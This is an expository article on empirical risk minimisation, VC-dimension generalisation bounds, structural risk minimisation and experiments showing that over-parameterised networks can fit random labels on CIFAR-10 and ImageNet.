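# Empirical risk minimisation, memorisation and generalisation in over-parameterised neural networks

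## What is empirical risk minimisation, and what counts as memorising?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the rule of choosing, from a set of candidate models, one with the smallest average error on the training examples. Engineers train most neural networks by some version of this rule. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs match the examples. However, matching the examples does not guarantee correct outputs for new inputs. A large enough network can match the examples perfectly in many different ways, only some of which work well on new inputs.

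### Risk and empirical risk

*Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) describes learning with three components. A generator draws inputs $x$ at random from a fixed, unknown distribution. A "supervisor" returns an output $y$ for each input, possibly with some randomness. A learning machine supplies a set of functions, and learning means choosing the one that best approximates the supervisor's outputs. When the task is labelling photographs, $x$ is a grid of pixel values, $y$ is the label a person would attach, and the set contains every function a given network can compute under some setting of its weights.

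The generator and the supervisor together define a distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$, and the training set consists of $n$ independent draws from it. This is a strong assumption because it requires future examples to come from the same $D$ as past ones, which fails when a hospital buys a new scanner. It also requires examples to be independent of each other, which fails for neighbouring frames of a film. Even when the assumption holds, a sample can be unrepresentative of $D$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, imagine a newcomer to an island who learns to judge papayas by colour and softness. If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, there is still a small chance that none of the ones the newcomer tries are tasty.

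A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The zero-one loss, which suits classification, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; the squared loss, which suits the prediction of quantities, is the squared difference between the predicted value and the true one. The risk of a model $f$, also called its expected risk, is its average loss over the whole distribution:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

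Under the zero-one loss this is the probability that $f$ gets a fresh example wrong. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $D$. The empirical risk replaces the unknown average with the average over the training examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

ERM over a class of models $F$ then takes

$$\hat{f} \in \arg\min_{f \in F} \hat{R}(f)$$

where the symbol $\in$ ("a member of") allows for several models that tie for the lowest score. Vapnik remarked that least squares and maximum likelihood, two standard methods of classical statistics, are both instances of the rule.

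If a model is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its empirical risk equals its risk on average over training sets. This generally fails for a model chosen by ERM, because ERM selects the model for its score on the same examples used to estimate its risk. Similarly, if a thousand people guess their way through a true-or-false test, somebody will get a high mark, but that person is no more likely than the others to do well on the next test. Researchers therefore estimate risk from the error on a test set that they don't use in training.

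The generalisation gap is the difference $R(f) - \hat{R}(f)$. *Discussion on generalization and margins* (Hsu, 2020) notes that "generalisation error" can mean either this gap or the test error itself. The distinction matters because risk is the sum of the empirical risk and the gap, so both must be small for the risk to be low.

Even the best possible model can have a risk above zero. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and if 70% of those with a certain colour and softness are tasty, the best prediction for them is "tasty", which is wrong 30% of the time. The model that predicts the most likely label for every input is the Bayes optimal predictor. Its risk is the Bayes risk, and another model's excess risk is its own risk minus the Bayes risk. When labels are noisy in this way, a model that fits every training label has an empirical risk of zero, which is lower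 than the risk any model can achieve on new examples.

### Training a network as an attempt at the rule

No formula yields the weights that minimise the empirical risk of a large network, so engineers approach them in small steps. The basic procedure is stochastic gradient descent. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, a 2016 survey, gives the step as

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \nabla f_{i_k}(w_k)$$

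Here $w_k$ is the list of all the weights after $k$ steps, $i_k$ is the number of a training example chosen at random, $f_{i_k}$ is the loss on that example, $\nabla$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\alpha_k$ sets the length of the step. Each step moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on one example. Because the example is chosen at random, the average direction over many steps reduces the empirical risk. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) contrasts this with the batch method, which uses the slope over the whole training set at every step and so needs far more computation per step.

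In practice, each training step uses a small subset of the examples. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) compared ERM with their own alternative. Some of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They trained each network on 128 examples at a time for 200 passes over the 50,000 training images, which is roughly 78,000 steps.

Such training is only an attempt at ERM, for several reasons. The zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere, so it has no slope to follow, and engineers instead minimise a smooth substitute and hope that the number of errors falls with it. The procedure may stop at weights that are not the best available. The objective often includes more than the empirical risk, and even the ERM baseline in the CIFAR-10 experiments used weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. During the first pass, every example is new to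 the network, so each step reduces, on average, the risk itself. The procedure concerns the training set alone only once examples repeat. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines minimising the risk and minimising the empirical risk as separate problems.

Empirical risk minimisation has long worked fairly well. Vapnik reported on a five-layer network trained this way to read digits, using 9,709 examples from a US Postal database. It misread 5.1% of 2,007 test digits, compared with about 2.5% for people.

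### A lookup table with a perfect score

A program with no neural network can show the problem with relying on ERM alone. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of equal size, including cats, ships and frogs. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose a program stores all 50,000 training images with their labels. Given an image, it returns the stored label if it finds an exact copy, and "cat" otherwise.

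This program has zero empirical risk, the lowest possible. If no test image is an exact copy of a training image, it labels all 10,000 test images "cat". Exactly 1,000 of them show cats, so its test error is 90%, the same as would be expected from picking one of ten labels at random. By comparison, Krizhevsky's simple baseline network had a test error of 18%, and one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained by ERM had 5.6%.

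If the programmer deletes the stored photographs and keeps only the answer "cat", the empirical risk (the error on the training images) rises from zero to 90%, the same as the error on new images. The generalisation gap falls from 90 percentage points to exactly zero, but the program is no more useful than before.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same construction in their papaya example. Their predictor returns the stored label for any fruit in the sample and "not tasty" for all others. Half of the possible fruits are tasty, so the error on new fruit is one half, however large the sample. One of their exercises is to show that this predictor is equivalent to checking whether some polynomial is at least zero. One solution is to multiply together the squared distances from a given fruit to every tasty fruit in the sample, and put a minus sign in front. The result is zero at those tasty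 fruits and negative everywhere else. The memorising predictor therefore belongs to an ordinary class of models, and ERM over that class may return it.

### Fitting, memorising and overfitting

Writers often treat a perfect fit, memorisation and overfitting as one thing. The lookup table makes them easy to confuse because it is an example of all three.

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. Checking this requires only the model and its training set. In an older sense, interpolation means predicting at points between known ones. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the older sense when it reports the common belief that deep networks interpolate well and extrapolate poorly. A model can interpolate in either sense without doing so in the other.

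Memorisation concerns a single label and what the rest of the data would have led the learner to predict. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a formal definition. For a learning algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and its $i$-th example,

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example, and the probabilities allow for randomness in training. The number is the change in the chance of the given label when the example is present. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the value exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5.

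With the lookup table, a photograph of a ship scores 1 under this definition, because the program returns "ship" when the photograph is in storage and "cat" when it isn't. A photograph of a cat scores 0, because the program is right either way. Of the 50,000 training images, 45,000 score 1, so the average score is 0.9, exactly the generalisation gap. Feldman points out that the average score and the generalisation gap are equal in general, in expectation over training sets. The first probability, averaged over the examples, is the accuracy on data in the training set, and the second is the accuracy on data outside it, for a learner trained on one example fewer.

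The equality helps to separate memorising from fitting. A network with no training errors and a test error of 5% has fitted all of its labels, but its average memorisation score is only about 0.05, because it would have predicted most of those labels without training on them. For example, it would have correctly labelled a clear photograph of a ship, one of 5,000 in the training set. If somebody has marked the same photograph "frog", the network can reproduce that label only by memorising it, because the other ships are evidence for the correct label. Feldman's score depends on the learner as well as the data. For example, the lookup table memorises the labels of ships that a competent network would have inferred.

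Overfitting concerns risk, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the word for a predictor that performs excellently on the training set but very poorly on the distribution it came from. A model can interpolate its training data without memorising or overfitting. If three training points lie exactly on a straight line, that line fits all of them. It memorises none, because the line through any two predicts the third, and it does not overfit if the true relationship is that line. A model that memorises a few wrong labels but misses others does not interpolate.

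Belkin (2019), in *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, quoted the textbook view that zero training error is a sign of overfitting and contrasted it with deep networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and still do very well on test data. Many researchers use the term "benign overfitting" when a perfect fit to noisy data does no harm. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, prefer "benign interpolation" because, they argue, "overfitting" already implies bad generalisation.

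### More parameters than examples

A model is over-parameterised when it has more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than training examples. A straight line has two parameters and can pass through any two points with different horizontal positions. A curve with more parameters than points can usually pass through all of them in infinitely many ways. Zhang and colleagues illustrated how common over-parameterised models had become with three networks from papers published between 2013 and 2015. One was trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 object classes, according to ImageNet's site.

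| Training data | Parameters | Training examples (rounded) | Parameters per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 million | 50,000 images | 20 |
| ImageNet | 100 million | 1 million images | 100 |
| One Billion Word | 20 billion | 1 billion words | 20 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded from three cases that the size of leading networks grew in proportion to their data. That is weak evidence for a general law, but the cases do show that the networks had many times more parameters than training examples.

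The lookup table for CIFAR-10 takes up about 154 megabytes, nearly all of it images. The labels alone, each one of ten classes, need only about 21 kilobytes. A network with a million weights, at the usual four bytes each, takes up 4 megabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the labels. By this count, the network could store every label without learning anything about ships or cats. The calculation doesn't show whether training would find such weights, but experiments with random labels have since shown that it can.

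Something other than fit to the data must therefore favour the useful models, and this is called inductive bias. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a learner that restricts the class of models in advance. The newcomer might consider only rules that label a rectangle of colour and softness as tasty, which rules out the lookup table once the sample holds more than a few scattered tasty fruits. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish such a restriction from a preference, which keeps every model in the class but favours some over others, for instance in how the learner breaks ties. Every learning algorithm needs one kind of bias or the other, because for any finite set of examples there are always models that agree on all of them and disagree about everything else.

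Restricting the choice of models to a small class can largely prevent memorisation. A large network's class contains both good classifiers and models that behave much like a lookup table of the training examples, all with zero empirical risk. Training error cannot rank these models, so the choice between them must depend on something else.

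## When does a low training error guarantee a low test error?

A low training error can be strong evidence of a low test error if the class of models is small, but it is no evidence if the class contains a lookup table for every possible sample. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out which classes allow the inference, in a theory that dates from the late 1960s. Their central notion is consistency. ERM is consistent for a class of models if, as the number of examples grows, the risk of the model it picks approaches the lowest risk in the class. Consistency doesn't guarantee a low risk, because the lowest risk in a poor class may still be high. In his 1991 paper, Vapnik asked when ERM is consistent and how fast the risk converges.

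### One model chosen in advance, or the best of many

Suppose somebody supplies a finished model $f$ together with $n$ examples that played no part in building it. Its error rate on those examples works like an opinion poll. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, apply it, limits the chance that the poll misleads by $\epsilon$ or more:

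$$P\left(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side drops to 5% at $\epsilon = 0.014$, so the measured error lies within 1.4 percentage points of the risk in at least 95% of samples. The bound does not depend on the size of the model, so with a test set of 10,000 photographs the same guarantee holds for a network with a billion weights as for a linear classifier.

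The inequality holds only if $f$ does not depend on the sample. Suppose somebody had filled the lookup table with 50,000 other photographs before anyone collected the CIFAR-10 training set. Its training error would be about 90%, the same as its risk. But for every possible training set, the class of all lookup tables contains a table that lists exactly that set, and ERM will select it.

A simple argument extends the inequality to a class of $m$ models. The chance that at least one model's training error differs from its test error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most the sum of the chances for each model, which is at most $2m\,e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With 10,000 examples, the margin at 95% confidence grows from 1.4 percentage points for one model to 3.0 for a million, because it depends on $m$ only through its logarithm. A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, however, and the bound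 is useless for infinite $m$.

### Uniform convergence

What ERM needs is for training error to be accurate for every model in the class at once. This is uniform convergence:

$$P\left(\sup_{f\in F}|R(f)-\hat{R}(f)|>\epsilon\right)\to 0 \quad \text{as } n\to\infty, \text{ for every } \epsilon > 0$$

The symbol $\sup$ stands for the largest gap over all models in the class. According to *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025), the central difficulty is that this largest gap may not shrink at all, even though the ordinary law of large numbers makes the gap shrink for each fixed model.

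An example shows why uniform convergence is enough. Suppose that every model's training error is within 2 percentage points of its risk. The model that ERM picks then has a risk at most 2 points above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the lowest-risk model in the class, which is at most 2 points above the lowest risk. The risk of ERM's model is therefore at most 4 points above the lowest risk in the class.

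Vapnik stressed the converse, that ERM is not consistent without uniform convergence. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) refined this into the "key theorem", which requires uniform convergence only in the direction where a model's risk exceeds its training error. Models whose training error exceeds their risk do little harm, because the best model in the class is a single fixed model and the ordinary law of large numbers applies to it. Vapnik concluded that any analysis of ERM's consistency must analyse the worst model in the class.

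The converse needs a qualification, because if a class contains a model that beats all the others on every input, ERM will always choose it, however badly the rest behave. Slides on Vapnik's theory by the Grupo Inteligencia Computacional, a research group at the University of the Basque Country, give a stricter definition that rules out such trivial cases. For any chosen level of risk, the lowest training error among the models at or above that level must converge to the lowest risk among them.

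### Counting labellings instead of models

Uniform convergence is hard to check directly, but Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to check it by counting. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain this method for problems with two labels.

The argument begins with an imaginary second sample of $n$ examples. If a model's training error is far from its risk, it will probably also be far from the model's error on the second sample. The comparison now involves only $2n$ inputs, whereas the risk depends on every input that could occur. There are at most $2^{2n}$ ways to put two labels on $2n$ inputs, so even an infinite class splits into finitely many groups whose members agree on all of those inputs. The sum over models becomes a sum over groups:

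$$P\left(\sup_{f\in F}|R(f)-\hat{R}(f)|>\epsilon\right) \le 2\,N(F,2n)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/4}$$

Here $N(F,2n)$ is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any $2n$ inputs. If the class can produce all $2^{2n}$, this number grows faster than the exponential shrinks, and the bound never becomes useful. If it grows only like a power of $n$, the bound tends to zero as $n$ increases.

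A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them with two labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter, or infinity if it can shatter arbitrarily large sets. The class of straight lines that divide a plane into two sides has VC dimension three. Three points that do not lie on one line have eight labellings, and some line produces each. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If three of the points lie on one line, no line separates the middle one from the outer two. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three corners. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

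Burges (1998) proved in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* that linear rules in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so linear rules for telling ships from everything else have VC dimension 3,073.

Once the number of points $n$ exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings a class can produce grows much more slowly. A class with VC dimension 3 can produce at most 166,751 labellings of 100 points, out of about $10^{30}$ possible ones. Several mathematicians proved the general bound in the early 1970s. It implies that either, for every size, a class can produce every labelling of some set of that size, or the number of labellings grows no faster than a power of $n$.

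It follows that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and that ERM can learn the class under exactly the same condition. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents this result as the fundamental theorem of the field. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every data distribution. A class with infinite VC dimension can still have uniform convergence for a particular distribution. For example, if only ten distinct inputs ever occur, even the class of all functions can label them in only 1,024 ways, so uniform convergence holds.

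### Why the number of parameters is not the capacity

For linear rules, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, counting the offset, but for other rules it can be larger or smaller.

Burges gives a counterexample, due to Levin and Denker, with a single parameter $\alpha$. The model labels a number $x$ as $+1$ if $\sin(\alpha x)$ is positive and as $-1$ otherwise. Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, as many as desired, with any labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The setting

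$$\alpha = \pi\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(1-y_i)\,10^i}{2}\right)$$

reproduces all of the labels. To give the first three points the labels $+1$, $-1$, $+1$, the formula yields $\alpha = 101\pi$. The sine is then taken at $10.1\pi$, $1.01\pi$ and $0.101\pi$, where it is positive, negative and positive. Each label of $-1$ adds a half turn at its own point. At larger points in the list it adds a whole number of full turns, which changes nothing, and at smaller points it adds too little to change the sign.

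The family can therefore shatter some set of every size, which is what it means for its VC dimension to be infinite. The single parameter $\alpha$ can store any number of labels because it can have unlimited digits. The family still cannot shatter every set. For example, no $\alpha$ gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels $+1, +1, -1, +1$.

Conversely, a class can have many parameters and a small capacity. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius $r$, and a linear rule must keep every point at least a distance $\rho$ from its dividing surface. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf bound the VC dimension of such rules by about $4r^2/\rho^2 + 1$. If $\rho$ is a fifth of the radius, the bound is about 101, even when each input has a million numbers.

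Capacity is also a property of the class, not of the individual models in it. A class of two networks, each with a billion fixed weights, can shatter at most one point. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a low-capacity class can consist entirely of models that are individually complex, and the guarantees still apply.

### How large the guarantee is

For a class with VC dimension $h$, Vapnik's 1991 paper gives

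$$P\left(\sup_{f\in F}|R(f)-\hat{R}(f)|>\epsilon\right) < \left(\frac{2ne}{h}\right)^{h} e^{-\epsilon^2 n}$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability $\eta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ turns this into a bound on risk. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every model in the class satisfies

$$R(f) < \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1\right)-\ln\eta}{n}}$$

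The square root is the confidence term. With a VC dimension of 100, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence ($\eta = 0.05$), the numerator inside it is $100(\ln 200 + 1) - \ln 0.05 \approx 633$. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.063, whose square root is 0.25. With 95% confidence, a model from this class with a training error of 2% therefore has a risk of at most 27%.

For the same 10,000 examples and the same confidence, the term grows with the VC dimension as follows.

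| VC dimension | Confidence term |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 540 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 3,700 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.30 |

At a VC dimension of 540, the bound guarantees no better accuracy than a coin toss, even when the training error is zero. Burges noted that the term added to the training error exceeds 1 once the VC dimension is more than about 37% of the number of examples. Beyond that point the bound is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1. When the VC dimension equals the number of examples, the class can fit every labelling of some sample of that size, so a perfect fit to such a sample is not evidence of a low test error.

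Making the term small requires many examples, even for simple models. For linear rules that pick out ships from 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the term is 0.52. For a VC dimension of 100, reducing the term to 0.05 requires about 400,000 examples. The constants also vary between versions of the theorem. The derivation by von Luxburg and Schölkopf gives a term of about 0.50 where Vapnik's formula gives 0.25.

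Vapnik also gave a tighter form of the bound for models with a small training error. At zero training error, it replaces the confidence term with four times its square. (His paper prints "two", but the inequality he starts from yields four.) This makes no difference at 10,000 examples, where the confidence term is 0.25 and four times its square is also 0.25. At 100,000 examples and the same VC dimension, it lowers the guaranteed risk from 9.3% to 3.5%.

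Burges tried to violate the bound with a "notebook classifier", a limited version of the lookup table. It stores the labels of the first $m$ training examples and gives one fixed answer to everything else. Half of the examples in the task belong to each class. The classifier's VC dimension is $m$. With 100 entries and 10,000 training examples, its training error is 49.5% and its risk is 50%. The gap is half a percentage point, while the bound allows for 25. The bound holds but is loose, because it has to cover the worst distribution and the worst model in the class.

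### Structural risk minimisation

When the number of examples is large compared with the VC dimension, the confidence term is small, so a low training error guarantees a low test error with high probability. Otherwise, Vapnik argued, learning needs a different principle, which he called structural risk minimisation (SRM), that keeps both the training error and the confidence term low.

The designer first arranges the models in nested classes, $S_1 \subset S_2 \subset \dots$, with increasing VC dimension. The procedure minimises the empirical risk within each class, then chooses the resulting model with the lowest guaranteed risk, Vapnik's name for the sum of the empirical risk and the confidence term.

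Suppose three nested classes have VC dimensions of 10, 100 and 1,000, and their best models have training errors of 30%, 8% and 2% on 10,000 examples. The guaranteed risks are about 39%, 33% and 65%. SRM picks the model with 8% training error, whereas ERM over the largest class would pick the one with 2%. Comparing several classes requires all of their bounds to hold at once, so each bound needs a stricter confidence level, as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe. The effect here is negligible, since the term added to the middle class's training error rises only from 0.2516 to 0.2518.

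As the VC dimension increases, the lowest training error falls and the confidence term rises. Their sum, the upper bound on test error, is high for very small classes, which underfit, falls to a minimum, and then rises for large classes, which overfit. The theorem establishes this classical trade-off curve only for the bound, although textbooks usually draw test error with the same U shape. Researchers later found that test error can fall a second time in models large enough to fit all the training data.

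The theory also doesn't determine which classes the designer should nest. If none of the small classes contains a good model, the model SRM selects will have either a high training error or a large penalty. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that judging whether a class suits a task remains informal and depends on domain knowledge.

### Three structures for a neural network, and a test on handwritten digits

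Vapnik described three ways to build nested classes from neural networks:

- **Architecture.** The designer increases the number of units in a hidden layer, one of the layers between input and output. Each larger network can compute everything that the smaller ones can.
- **Learning procedure.** The architecture stays fixed, but the length of the weight vector may not exceed a limit, and each class has a higher limit than the last. In practice, weight decay takes the place of a strict limit, with a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights.
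- **Preprocessing.** The network stays fixed, and the designer blurs the input to a greater or lesser degree. Blurring removes detail that the network could otherwise use to tell training examples apart.

A theorem supports weight decay for linear rules. Vapnik, in *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, bounds the VC dimension by $\min(C, d) + 1$ when the $d$-dimensional inputs have length at most 1 and the squared length of the weights is at most $C$. The bound applies only to rules whose output must be at least 1 in absolute value on each point, since otherwise one could shrink all the weights without changing any label. For networks with several layers, Vapnik proposed weight decay as a structure but did not calculate a VC dimension.

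In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues examined the trade-off by training linear classifiers on 600 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, and testing them on 600 others. As they strengthened the weight decay, training error rose, while test error fell from 12.7% to 6.3% and then rose again. The guaranteed risk was lowest at the same strength of weight decay as the test error. This is good evidence that the bound can identify the right amount of capacity, but not that its value is accurate, because the researchers rescaled the guaranteed risk to fit it on the same plot.

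They also fed the classifier products of pairs of pixels, which raised the number of weights to 66,049, about 110 for every training example. With weight decay and some blurring, they estimated its capacity at 196, and its test error fell to 0.8%. The estimate counts each direction in weight space according to how strongly the data determine it relative to the penalty. Because it depends on the training data, it is an "effective" capacity and not the VC dimension in the theorem. Still, the experiment is an early case of a model that predicted well with far more parameters than examples.

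The larger test used digits from US postal codes, on which a five-layer network built by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues had made 5.1% errors under ERM. They warned that both the training and test sets contained ambiguous and mislabelled digits, so a perfect fit was not a sensible goal. Vapnik reported three improvements on the 5.1% error rate.

| Method | Test error | Errors on 2,007 digits (approximate) |
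|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.1% | 102 |
| SRM with a special form of weight decay | 4.1% | 82 |
| SRM with a smoothing transformation of the input | 3.95% | 79 |
| SRM with local estimation | 3.3% | 66 |

Local estimation fits a simple model to the training examples nearest to each new input, instead of fitting one model to all of them. This adds a second trade-off, because a wider neighbourhood contains more examples, which makes the confidence term smaller, but a simple model fits them less well.

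Vapnik took the results as proof that large gains require new principles rather than small changes to algorithms. The drop from 102 errors to 66 is too large to put down to chance, but the difference of three errors between weight decay and smoothing could be chance. The results also don't separate the effect of controlling capacity from that of knowing something about digits. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalled that his record error rate of 3.3% lasted three months, until Patrice Simard reached 2.5%, about the human error rate, with "tangent distances". These compare two images after allowing for small shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The method succeeded by building in the knowledge that such changes don't alter which digit an image shows.

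### When the condition fails

For a class with infinite VC dimension, the theorem implies only that no guarantee covers every distribution, not that the class must generalise badly. Burges called the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, a "cautionary tale" on this point. The classifier makes no training errors, provided that no two identical inputs have different labels, and its VC dimension is infinite, yet it often predicts well.

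In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is $-1$ below 0.5 and $+1$ from 0.5 upwards. A lookup table that answers $+1$ to every input it has not stored has a risk of 50%, like the papaya predictor. A nearest-neighbour classifier that stores the same examples is wrong only between 0.5 and the midpoint of the closest training examples on either side of 0.5. With 1,000 examples, its risk averages about 0.05%. Both models are valid results of ERM over the class of all functions, so a bound based on the VC dimension of that class is the same for both.

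Deep networks form such rich classes that the VC bound exceeds 1, so the theory gives no guarantee for them. That by itself is no reason to expect a high test error. The VC dimension doesn't depend on the distribution, so the bound has to hold even for distributions that never occur in practice. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a rich class may still work well on a restricted range of distributions that suit it. The bound also has to hold for the worst model in the class, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf report a frequent criticism that natural learning methods do not tend to pick the worst one.

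## Can large networks fit data that contains nothing to learn?

Gradient descent starts from random weights and stops after a limited number of steps, so it may reach only a small, well-behaved part of a network's vast class of models. That part would have a smaller capacity, which researchers call effective capacity, and Vapnik's guarantees could still explain why large networks predict well. If so, training should fail on examples whose labels follow no rule.

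In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the same networks in the same way on photographs with their true labels and on the same photographs with random labels. Each photograph kept the same random label throughout training, so a network could memorise that label but could not use it to predict the label of any other photograph.

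### An earlier warning about network size

There was already some reason to doubt that the number of weights measures capacity. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) describes networks with one hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with every image shrunk to 100 pixels. Each hidden unit then has 110 weights, 100 for the inputs and 10 for the outputs. On MNIST, 32 units (3,520 weights) were enough to fit all 50,000 training digits. Test error kept falling in larger networks and did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the examples, although according to the classical trade-off curve it should rise once a network is large enough to fit the training data.

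To test whether larger networks generalise better only because they can approximate the true function more closely, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a tiny network, with four hidden units for MNIST, and changed every label that disagreed with its predictions. The tiny network now matched every label, so larger ones could not approximate the labels any better, yet their test error was still lower. The researchers then gave 5% of the examples random labels, expecting larger networks to fit the noise and generalise worse, but found no significant overfitting. They suspected that the training procedure itself favours simple fits. Because 95% of the labels still followed a rule, the experiment could not show how much noise a network can fit.

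### Six versions of CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues prepared six versions of the CIFAR-10 training data.

| Version | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Original | Original |
| Partly corrupted labels | Original | Each replaced, with probability $p$, by a random class |
| Random labels | Original | All random |
| Shuffled pixels | Pixels rearranged in the same way for every image | Original |
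| Random pixels | Pixels rearranged differently for each image | Original |
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers with the mean and variance of the real images | Original |

The three versions with altered images leave different amounts to learn. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way destroys no information. This makes no difference to a fully connected network, because every unit in its first layer receives every pixel, but it hampers a convolutional network, which detects patterns in small neighbourhoods of pixels. Rearranging each image's pixels differently preserves only its mixture of pixel values, and replacing the pixels with Gaussian noise leaves nothing to learn.

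The main network was a small version of Inception, a convolutional design, with 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 per training image. Stochastic gradient descent brought its training error to zero on all six versions of the data, with the same settings that the researchers used for the true labels. They also trained a small AlexNet, an older convolutional design, and two fully connected networks. The table gives accuracies without weight decay or data augmentation. One version of Inception lacks batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs within each batch of examples.

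| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

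After training on random labels, no network did meaningfully better on the test images than the 10% expected from guessing. Inception's generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points matches that of the lookup table. AlexNet failed to fit about 90 of the 50,000 random labels and the smallest network about 330, so these two did not quite reach zero training error. On the true labels, five networks with identical training accuracy differed by up to 35 percentage points in test accuracy. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) reprinted all of these figures unchanged in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

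Random labels slowed training only a little, with fully random labels taking at most about four times as long to fit as true ones on the researchers' plot. The loss took longer to start falling because similar photographs with unrelated labels pull the weights in different directions. Once the network began to fit, after several passes over the data, it converged quickly. It fitted random pixels and Gaussian noise faster than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this is because noise images lie further apart than two photographs of frogs do, which makes them easier to label differently.

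The networks fitted every training label at every level of corruption. With half the labels replaced ($p = 0.5$), about 45% are wrong, because a replaced label is still correct one time in ten. Test error rose steadily with $p$ until, at $p = 1$, it reached 90%, which is chance level. At intermediate levels, the networks predicted better than chance on test data even though they had fitted all of the wrong labels.

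Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same result on a much larger scale when they gave random labels to all the training photographs in ImageNet. A larger Inception network learned about 1.22 million of these labels (95.20%), with settings that nobody had tuned for the purpose. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

### Switching the regularisers on and off

Perhaps networks predict well on real data because of the restraints that engineers add to training. Zhang and colleagues examined three: weight decay; dropout, which disables a random selection of units at each training step; and data augmentation, which trains the network on copies of the images altered by, for example, random cropping or changes in brightness.

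On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, and AlexNet's from 76.07% to 81.22%. Inception with neither was more accurate than AlexNet with both. Weight decay alone raised Inception's accuracy by 0.3 points, but adding it to cropping lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet.

| Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
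|---|---|---|---|
| True | Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| True | Augmentation | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| True | Weight decay | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | Dropout and weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Random | Weight decay | 87.81% | 0.12% |
| Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |

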